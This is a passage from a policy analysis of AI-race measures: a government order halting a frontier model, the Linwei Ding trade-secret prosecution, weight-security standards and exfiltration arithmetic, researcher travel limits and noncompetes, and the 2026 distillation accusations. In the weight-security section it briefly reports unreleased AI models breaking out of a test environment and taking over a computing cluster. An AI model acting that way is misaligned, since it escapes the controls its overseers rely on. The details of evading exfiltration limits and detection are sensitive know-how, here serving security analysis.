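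The shutdown could also have let Anthropic run experiments on chips that had been serving Fable 5 customers, although many of those customers probably switched to older models, which need chips too. But Anthropic lost some revenue and had to put staff on the new classifier. It is unclear whether its research slowed at all.

The longer-lasting effect is probably on releases. On the same day as the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at the government's request only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that after the Fable 5 order no sensible developer will release a frontier model without asking first. Anthropic has promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and compute for joint research. These promises mostly concern testing before release,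 so they fall well short of the proposals for approval of research inside labs. While officials test an unreleased model, its developer can already use it to build the next one, but competitors cannot buy access to it. Controls on release could therefore lengthen the leader's head start.

Export controls on a model can slow follower labs a little, because a lab without access to Fable 5 cannot train on its answers. But followers could still use other strong models, and the ban lasted less than three weeks.

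### How well a government can enforce such an order

The order worked faster than the chip controls. Commerce took 17 months after inspecting Megaspeed to put it on the Entity List, whereas Anthropic complied on the evening it received the letter. A hosted model has a chokepoint because every prompt goes through servers that the developer controls, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can function only where physical chokepoints exist. Commerce had only one company to deal with, and anyone who tried to open Fable 5 could see whether that company was complying. Commerce could also threaten penalties without waiting for harm, although foreign users had already had access to Fable 5 for three days.

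Much of that ease came from shutting the models down for everyone. A ban that separated users by nationality would be much harder to police. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, writing in the National Law Review, points out that companies build models into internal tools and automated systems, so a foreign employee may use a controlled model without logging in to it. Each business customer would have to work out which of its staff, contractors and affiliates were foreign persons and block them in every such tool. Officials would then depend on thousands of customers' records and, for use inside Anthropic, on the company's own logs.

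Users who lose one model can also switch to a competitor or to an open model that no single company can turn off. Semafor reports that European officials and other US allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. If such orders became common, these countries would have more reason to develop their own models or use Chinese ones.

The chokepoint exists only while the developer holds every copy of the weights. Someone who stole them could run the model on other servers, where an order to Anthropic would have no effect.

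## Theft of weights and research secrets: the Linwei Ding prosecution

Security measures are meant to keep model weights and research secrets inside the lab, and criminal law punishes people who steal them. The leading American case on AI secrets is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied confidential files about the company's AI data centres while setting up a business in China. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026, but the judge later overturned half of the convictions and sentenced him to just under a year in prison.

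### How Ding took the files and how Google found out

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps its chips run AI workloads efficiently, which gave him authorised access to the files. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading them to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. He copied text from Google's documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Google logged some transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

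Less than a month after the first upload, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for running large clusters of AI chips. A Zhisuan document he circulated mentioned the company's experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

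The indictment sorts the stolen secrets into seven categories. Three concern the AI chips Google designs, two its systems built from purchased graphics processors, and two a custom network card. None covers model weights or training methods, so the files would mainly have helped a company get more out of a large stock of chips.

The government's count of the files grew as the case went on. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged more than 500, and the 2025 version more than 1,000. The final figure was 1,255 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Only some of this material was alleged to be trade secrets.

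Google first detected an upload by Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second account while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, but did not mention the earlier uploads, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It cut off his access and searched his network history. The search found the main uploads, 19 months after they began. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google office while he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

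Google's records already contained the evidence, but nobody looked for it until Ding had publicly promoted his company. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who follows such cases, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree". A more discreet employee might have left with the files unnoticed.

### What the prosecution had to prove

Under federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it and it has economic value because others do not know it. Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Prosecutors pointed to Google's badge checks, two-factor logins, monitoring and restrictions on who could open the files.

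Ding faced seven counts each of two offences:

- **Theft of trade secrets** requires proof that he knowingly took or copied a secret without permission, intended to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The maximum sentence is 10 years a count.
- **Economic espionage** requires proof that he knowingly took or copied a secret and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government or a body or agent acting for one. The maximum is 15 years a count.

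Neither offence requires the thief to have used the secret. The defence lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury still convicted him after three hours.

The espionage counts failed because the best evidence that Ding planned to work with the state dated from after the uploads he was charged over. Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled that a foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. But prosecutors still had to show what Ding intended or knew when he took the files. The charged uploads ended in April 2023, while the evidence, which included an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, came from that autumn and winter.

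Prosecutors argued that Ding had planned from the start to work with the Chinese state, and that he continued the same crime in December 2023 by downloading the files to his own computer. Judge Chhabria answered that they had never told the jury the download was itself a theft. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. He noted that nothing in the trial evidence linked the people Ding worked with in China to the state, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

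The theft convictions stood. In June Chhabria had described "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Distinguishing between intent to benefit a company and intent to benefit a government makes sense in criminal law, but it matters less for the spread of technology, because a private start-up can help China catch up whether or not its founder had the government in mind when he took the files.

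On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc* reports. Before the hearing, The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* predicted that the sentence would depend on how the guidelines treated the value of the files and whether Ding meant to use them commercially. The loss is hard to estimate without evidence that he used the files.

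Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, Hess (2026) reports that the sanctions covered five entities.

### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

Stealing a model's weights would require moving far more data than the documents Ding stole. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the model to one megabyte a second, copying it takes about 11.6 days. A thief who uses only 5% of that limit to avoid notice needs about 231 days. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve both times but make the model somewhat worse.

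A single limit for a whole company would not work, because a large AI service sends out too much text. At roughly four bytes a token, the 10^13 tokens a day that Chan and colleagues estimated for OpenAI's hardware come to 40 terabytes, enough to hide 40 copies of the model. The limit has to apply to each group of servers instead. If 1,000 groups shared the work equally, each would send 40 gigabytes a day, and a thief who controlled all of one group's traffic would need 25 days to send out one copy. Someone could still carry the weights out on a drive, so developers also have to control physical access to the machines.

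Traffic limits are useless for protecting ideas. A one-page description of a decisive training method takes about 3,000 bytes as plain text and would pass through the same connection in 3 milliseconds. Ding's 14,000 pages would take 42 seconds as plain text, or about 23 minutes at 100 kilobytes a page. An employee could also memorise the method, and may be free to take much of that general knowledge to a new job.

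Anyone with the chips to run stolen weights can use them immediately, but the weights capture only one model at one point in time. Stolen research methods can improve every later model, though applying them takes skilled engineers. A follower that steals a method for cutting training compute by two thirds gains as much as if it had tripled its training chips.

Secrets also lose value as others discover them. Schneider and Mittelsteadt argued in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* (2023) that any lead in algorithms would be "fleeting at best" because of espionage, open-source work and researchers changing employers. If they are right, secrecy may delay followers by months rather than years, though even that could matter a great deal if AI research is accelerating.

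### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of security, each corresponding to a group of attackers. A developer at a given level should be able to stop most attacks from that group and from weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
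| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

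A lone employee like Ding belongs at level 3, despite his small budget, because he starts with access that an outsider would have to gain. The higher levels require fewer copies of the weights, tighter limits on which people and software can access them, and hardware that keeps the weights encrypted during use. RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The levels cover only weights, so a lab could score well on them while its training methods leaked.

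### Where labs and governments stand

In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted that a state would succeed if it made stealing the company's weights a top priority. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls under its ASL-3 standard, including a limit on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. The standard is meant to protect against most criminal groups, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. It roughly matches RAND's third security level, except for the important gap on sophisticated insiders.

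Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in 2025, recommends about security level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI development and level 4 for models that could fully automate it. These are the companies' own accounts and targets, and outsiders can do little to check them.

AI agents have made the insider problem harder. IFP recounts that in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and took over one of the company's computing clusters. A lab that automates its research has to give agents access to code and experiments, and with that access they can pose some of the same risks as a dishonest employee.

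Government standards are less developed. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security data centres, mainly for military and intelligence use. A year later, IFP was still recommending that the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. California law and the EU's voluntary code of practice both leave companies much of the choice of protection. California requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, and the EU code asks them to specify which attackers they intend to stop.

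### How well a government could enforce security

A binding security standard for weights looks fairly enforceable. Only a few companies train frontier models, inspectors could check where the weights are stored and who can access them, and the precautions would apply before a theft. But inspectors would need technical skill and deep access to the labs, and a lab could pass an inspection and still miss a patient attacker.

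Research secrets also meet the same tests poorly. They can be spread across thousands of documents and the memories of everyone who worked on them. Officials usually depend on the company to notice a theft, and Google took 19 months to notice this one, even though it had the logs and a strong commercial reason to look.

Criminal punishment also comes late. More than four years passed between Ding's first upload and his sentence. If he had left for China before the FBI acted, the United States would have had little chance of bringing him back, because the two countries have no extradition treaty. Prosecution may fail even when the defendant has closer ties to the Chinese state. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that the Justice Department dropped its case against the state-owned Pangang Group in July 2026. Sanctions can make business harder for a foreign company,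 but the company keeps what it has learned.

### Effects on the pace of research

Security slows developers who would otherwise catch up by stealing, but nobody outside the labs and intelligence agencies knows how much they steal now. Ding's case provides little evidence on this, because prosecutors did not have to prove that Zhisuan used the files. Theft will matter more as AI systems do more research. Somebody who steals the weights of a model that can do a researcher's job gets as many automated researchers as their chips can run. Better chip controls would then limit the use of stolen weights, and those controls would be harder to get around if labs had better security.

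Security slows the leader's research, because researchers lose time if they need approval to run an experiment or cannot see what another team has learned. Suppose a leader is 12 months ahead and strict security slows its work by 10%. After a year its lead will be 10.8 months if the follower keeps up its old pace. Now suppose that without the extra security, a theft that wipes out the whole lead has probability p. The expected lead is then 12 × (1 − p) months, so security protects the lead better if p is above 10%. If a theft would wipe out only half the lead, p has to be above 20%.

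These numbers are invented, but they show why a company may do less about security than a government would want. The company bears all of the delay, while much of the harm from a theft may fall on other people. The only direct effect on the frontier is that it moves more slowly, by 10% in this example. A government could therefore use strict security rules to slow the leader modestly, though it would have little control over which research they delayed.

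### What a secure lead is used for

Supporters of tighter security, including IFP, hope that a lab with a secure lead will use some of that time to take precautions. A lab that is a year ahead could spend three months testing a dangerous model and still be first. But if a rival steals the model during those three months, the delay protects nobody, and the rival may run the model without safeguards.

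Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman put this reasoning into a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses a level of caution s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Caution costs capability, so the team with the highest capability minus caution wins. Enmity, e, measures how much teams mind losing. At e = 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

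s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. If it were any more cautious, the second team would gain by cutting its own caution and overtaking.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of avoiding disaster is 40%. If better security raised the lead to 0.3, the chance would rise to 60%. But if rivals feared a permanent American advantage and enmity rose to 0.75, the chance would fall back to 40%.

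The model also helps explain why security against China may not make American labs more cautious. The lead that matters is over a lab's nearest rival, often another American lab, and stopping Chinese spies does not widen it. The model leaves out the danger that the leader may use the extra time to get further ahead. A lab that expects to keep its discoveries to itself gains more from winning, so it has more reason to race. IFP itself warns that automated research could widen the gap between a company's internal and public models, and so concentrate power in the company.

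Secrecy can discourage risk-taking. In the same model, teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that giving up a little caution would be enough to win. But secrecy can keep regulators from seeing how fast a lab is moving.

The case for protecting weights is strong even if a secure lead does not make labs careful, because theft can put a dangerous model in the hands of people who remove its safeguards. The claim that security will give labs time to be cautious is weaker. Security lowers the competitive risk of caution for the leading lab, but a lab under pressure from investors and domestic rivals may well use the time to work on its next model. A government that helps labs defend against foreign spies could ask for safety commitments in return.

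## Limits on researchers' movement: China's travel restrictions and California's ban on noncompetes

Stealing files is a crime, but researchers who change jobs take years of know-how with them, and the law lets them use most of it. A government can slow the spread of this know-how by stopping researchers from leaving the country, or by letting employers stop them from joining a competitor. China now restricts foreign travel for some AI researchers and founders. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast refuses to enforce noncompetes, which are contract terms that bar people from working for a competitor after they leave.

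### China's travel limits

The first reports date from early 2025. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that the US would detain executives as bargaining chips. GZERO Media (2025) notes that the warnings came from local officials and that there was no formal ban.

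According to NDTV, The Information reported around the same time that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key research staff. The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government initiated this, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected.

The reporting for 2026 is stronger. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May, says that selected people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval before any trip abroad. Officials select them for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. In September, China extended the rule to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Both articles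 rely on unnamed sources, and the number of people affected is unknown. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* claims that top engineers at private companies also have to hand in their passports. Bloomberg mentions that practice only at state-owned enterprises, so the wider claim is best treated as rumour.

China has also published a formal rule, the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (Sinocism, 2026, in translation), which took effect on 15 September 2026. The commerce ministry and other central departments may bar citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. This ban has no fixed term, while other exit bans in the same article last from six months to three years. The authorities must normally explain a ban in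 writing, but they need not tell the person about it if doing so could affect national security.

The regulation does not explain the approval lists that Bloomberg described. According to two lawyers, Song and Guan (2026), a ban under the regulation requires a violation, and a person's job or employer is not enough. The people on the lists have apparently broken no rule. China therefore seems to have an unpublished system for people it considers too valuable to lose, in addition to its published rules for violators.

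Even the published rule gives officials wide discretion. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), said outsiders would learn how China uses the rule only from actual cases. Timewell (2026), a Japanese company's column, had found no such cases by 6 November, though the secrecy exception may keep some bans from ever becoming public.

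### The Manus founders

Manus, which makes an AI agent for multi-step tasks, began in China and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore in 2025. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. It questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. The authorities had brought no charges.

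In April China ordered Meta to undo the purchase. By August Beijing was planning to lift the travel ban once the companies had separated, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*. In October Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reported that Xiao was free to travel and that Manus had raised more than $500 million. His ban therefore lasted at most about seven months and seems to have served mainly as leverage over the deal.

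The ban came late as a way to protect know-how. Meta had taken about 100 Manus employees into its Singapore organisation and cut their access to its internal systems only in early June, as 이 reports in *20억달러 인수 뒤집고 출국까지 통제… 중국의 AI 인재 ‘방어전’*. That gave the two companies about five months to learn from each other. Undoing the sale could return the shares and the software, but Meta's engineers kept whatever they had learned.

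Chinese researchers can still move between companies within China. A core researcher on DeepSeek's R1 model went to ByteDance, and another who had worked on DeepSeek's early language models went to Tencent. ByteDance responded to similar poaching by offering a new kind of equity to the roughly 2,000 people in its AI research division. China's travel restrictions may therefore keep a method inside the country but still let it spread quickly among Chinese labs.

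### California's statute and Britain's paid waits

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that stops someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. The rule dates from 1872, and its main exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court refused to add an exception for narrow or reasonable restraints on employees. Since January 2024, another section has extended the ban to contracts signed in other states and allowed employees to sue over them.

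California employers can still require confidentiality and sue over stolen trade secrets, but the state's courts will not stop an employee from taking a new job just because they would inevitably draw on the old employer's secrets. The former employer needs evidence that someone actually took or used a secret, which is hard to find when the secret is in someone's head.

British courts enforce a noncompete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind used noncompetes of six months for some of its UK staff and up to a year for some senior researchers, and paid them during that time. Google said it used such terms selectively. The pay makes the noncompetes easier to defend, but a year is a long absence from a field that changes every few months.

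### What noncompetes do to mobility

Michigan provides a cleaner test of how much noncompetes matter than California does, because California differs from other states in many other ways. In 1985 Michigan's legislature passed an antitrust law that also repealed an old ban on noncompetes, apparently by accident. The repeal is unlikely to have been a response to trends in inventors' mobility, so any later drop in mobility is easier to attribute to noncompetes.

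Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used US patent records to track inventors' moves between employers. They compared how mobility changed after 1985 in Michigan and in states that still refused to enforce noncompetes, controlling for upheavals in the car industry. Mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to the other states. It fell more for inventors with employer-specific skills and for those in narrow technical fields, and both groups resemble researchers at AI labs.

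Patent records miss people who never patent and job changes that don't show up from one patent to the next. The figure also measures how often people changed employers, which is only weak evidence of how much knowledge they took with them. I would not assume it applies to AI labs, where competitors may pay researchers enough to make waiting a year worthwhile.

Marx, Singh and Fleming found in a 2015 follow-up that the change in the law also drove inventors out of Michigan to states that did not enforce noncompetes. The more productive and better-connected inventors were more likely to leave. A rule that helps one company keep its staff can therefore cause the region to lose some of its best people.

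### How long a secret lasts

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, published retention figures for AI labs in 2025. About 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, OpenAI loses about 18% of its staff a year and Anthropic about 11%. Some of those people go to universities, start-ups or other industries, so the share who join a direct competitor is smaller.

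Suppose 20 people know a secret and each has a 10% chance a year of leaving for a competitor. On average, two leave each year, so the first leaves after about six months. The table shows how different rules change the average time until a competitor has someone who knows the secret.

| Rule | Average time |
|---|---|
| No limits | 6 months |
| 8% less mobility, as in Michigan | 6.5 months |
| One-year wait for half of the 20 people | about 10 months |
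| One-year wait for all 20 people | 18 months |

The numbers are invented and assume that the prospect of a wait doesn't affect anyone's decision to leave. With these numbers, a modest drop in mobility gains the lab only about two weeks, while a compulsory wait can gain it a year. The third row matters for a company with staff in both London and California, because the secret will probably leak through California first. Limiting who knows the secret may work better than either rule. If only two people know it, it takes five years on average to leak, even with no limits on their movement.

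Paid waits between jobs also reduce the number of people doing research. If 10% of researchers leave each year and all of them wait a year, about 9% of all researchers are idle at any time. Long waits would slow the leading labs a little, as would strict security rules.

### Visas and the supply of researchers

American labs depend heavily on people from abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied authors at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference, and found that 38% of top-tier researchers at US institutions earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The figures use the country of first degree to represent origin and cover universities as well as companies, so the share of foreign-born staff at frontier labs may differ.

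The US can restrict this supply through visas. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions to bring in workers from outside the country on H-1B visas, the usual route for skilled workers. A lab that pays top researchers millions can afford the fee, but a university or a small start-up may not be able to. Li, a researcher at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, expects a similar split in movement between the US and China, according to *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), in which elite researchers and founders may still move but students and mid-career engineers may move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said, meaning the knowledge that people pass on by working together.

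Visa limits would probably not deprive Chinese labs of researchers. Zegart and Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China for study or work. The limits might even help those labs by sending Chinese researchers home. This happened with Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The US government barred him from leaving for about five years on suspicion of communism, then let him go to China in 1955. His knowledge was still useful after the delay, and he led China's missile programme.

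### Whether travel limits drive people away

China's limits may have a similar effect. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* reports that founders continue to move to Singapore, though more discreetly. Some now start their companies there and forgo Chinese subsidies. Several recent arrivals said they decided not to return because of reports of restrictions on relatives.

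Money is another strong motive. The managers of one company in Singapore believed it would be worth 10 to 15 times as much in America as in China. The interviews cannot show how much each motive matters or whether more people are leaving than before. But anyone who expects to become important enough for the approval list has a good reason to leave first.

Travel restrictions prevent China from losing talent, but they also cut off some of the knowledge it needs to catch up. Because China is behind, its researchers who attend conferences or work abroad may bring back more knowledge than they give away.

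### How enforceable are limits on movement?

Border guards can check passports, and former employers can usually find out where someone now works, but neither can observe what that person tells new colleagues. To find out, the authorities would have to follow hundreds or thousands of researchers. Exit bans and noncompetes apply before a secret spreads, unless the researcher has already left. But researchers can also share knowledge without moving. Contractors in Chengdu do most of the engineering for the Singapore company with the high hopes for its value, and they can share their methods over a video call.

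Democracies would find China's travel restrictions hard to copy. The US Supreme Court held in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958) that the Constitution protects the freedom to travel abroad, although it has since let the government revoke a passport on national security grounds. The US can more easily restrict what people do abroad than whether they leave. Since October 2022, its chip rules have required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chipmaking in China, and some foreign suppliers responded by withdrawing American staff from Chinese plants. A similar rule for AI research might deter people from joining a Chinese lab, but it would not stop American labs from hiring each other's researchers.

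### When AI systems do more of the research

As AI systems take over more research, a growing share of the knowledge will be held in model weights, code and experiment records. A lab could then lose its methods without losing any employees, so limits on researchers' movement would control less of the knowledge that spreads. China is already extending its controls beyond people. In October 2026 it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of its most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Exporters must register transfers of these technologies even before the rules are final, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains.

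Faster research could make waiting periods more effective at protecting the knowledge that people still carry. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a researcher who waited a year would miss ten years of progress at today's pace. Labs might also need fewer people, so there would be fewer to restrict. But those who remained might understand the whole automated system, so losing even one could matter more.

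## Copying a model through its answers: the 2026 dispute over distillation

A company can copy some of what a rival's model does by asking the model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers, without hiring the rival's researchers or stealing its files. In 2026 three American labs and the White House accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The companies had probably broken the labs' terms of service, but it is much less clear that distillation itself breaks any US law.

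### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Google researchers developed the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition. In its original form, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible output. A rival usually sees only the text that the teacher returns, so it has to work with that:

1. It gets access to the teacher, usually through an API, the interface that lets customers' software send prompts to a model.
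2. It writes thousands or millions of prompts that concentrate on the skills it wants, such as fixing faults in software.
3. It collects the answers and, if it can, the reasoning traces, which are the written steps that lead to an answer.
4. It discards the bad answers and trains the student to respond to each prompt as the teacher did.

The teacher can also write practice problems for the student or grade the student's attempts.

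Distillation saves the most where training is expensive. Labs teach models to reason and write code largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. Most attempts at hard problems fail, and every attempt uses compute. If the student solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 tries, it needs about 1,000 attempts to produce one good solution to learn from. If the teacher solves that kind of problem half the time, the student can instead get a good solution from about two of the teacher's answers. The teacher's owner has already paid for the compute used in the failed attempts, which is why IFP describes distillation as free-riding on American labs' reinforcement learning.

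Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, however, that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training but not steal a whole model. The student model still has to learn from trillions of words of other text first. Anthropic's accusations concern about 16 million exchanges. If each contained 2,000 tokens of answers, they would total 32 billion tokens, or 0.3% of a 10-trillion-token training set. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, they would cost about $480,000, which is very little for a lab that trains large models. Small student models also learn less from a large teacher, so limits on chips reduce what a follower can gain.

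### The accusations and China's reply

In a February 2026 memo to the House of Representatives' China committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to avoid detection, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had hidden their traffic behind other companies' routing services.

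Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed on 23 February with the most detailed description. In it, Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic believes it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
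| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents and the coordination of tools |

The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also reach. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because many accounts sent similar prompts about the same few skills, and some shared payment methods or were active at the same times.

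Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The companies allegedly bought it from proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

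Google has reported similar attempts to extract capabilities from its Gemini models. The White House later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 partly on data illicitly obtained from American labs, as Chris McGuire recounted in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

China has rejected the allegations and threatened "countermeasures" if the US uses them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the US response as a new round of technology controls that reflects unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

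### What the evidence shows

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that made the accusations, and outsiders cannot inspect their logs. Microsoft's security researchers reported in 2024 that people apparently linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, but Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

The House China committee identified two public software tools and three intermediaries that offered closed American models to Chinese technology companies and universities, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. This supports Anthropic's description of the proxy services but does not prove that any particular customer trained a model on the answers.

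How much distillation helped is harder to establish than whether it happened. On 20 November the China committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported jointly that "much" of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese labs keep up. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude, yet its models are among China's strongest. DeepSeek may also have distilled other models, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

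Labs that are behind have other ways to catch up. Several labs built their own reasoning models soon after OpenAI released its first. Epoch AI suggests that simply knowing something is possible can lead other labs to try to reproduce it.

Countering distillation could add about seven months to the US lead, which IFP puts at about eight months today. IFP attributes the seven-month figure only to "a US industry estimate", so it should be treated as a claim by an industry that would benefit from restrictions. Epoch AI's figure of seven months measures something different, the average gap between American and Chinese models since 2023. That gap has ranged from four to 14 months. If the industry estimate is right, the lead without distillation would be about 15 months, slightly more than the widest gap Epoch has measured.

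Anthropic has claimed that a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible if the US and its allies stop both distillation and evasion of the chip controls. Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation study how much distillation contributes before Congress adopts stronger measures. One way to do this would be to train two copies of the same student model, only one of them on a teacher model's answers, and compare the results.

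### Do American companies do the same?

Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, such as Google's Gemini Flash models. Academics also distil commercial models for research, and Toner notes that the industry largely accepts this if the academics do not build a competing product.

American companies also distil each other's models. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts to use one.

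Critics also accuse the labs of hypocrisy, since the labs trained their own models on internet text and images without asking most of the people who made them. This weakens the labs' claim that learning from somebody else's output is theft, but it does not excuse a company that gives a false identity to get around a ban. Scale also matters, and the 150,000 exchanges alleged against DeepSeek may be closer to common practice than the 13 million alleged against MiniMax.

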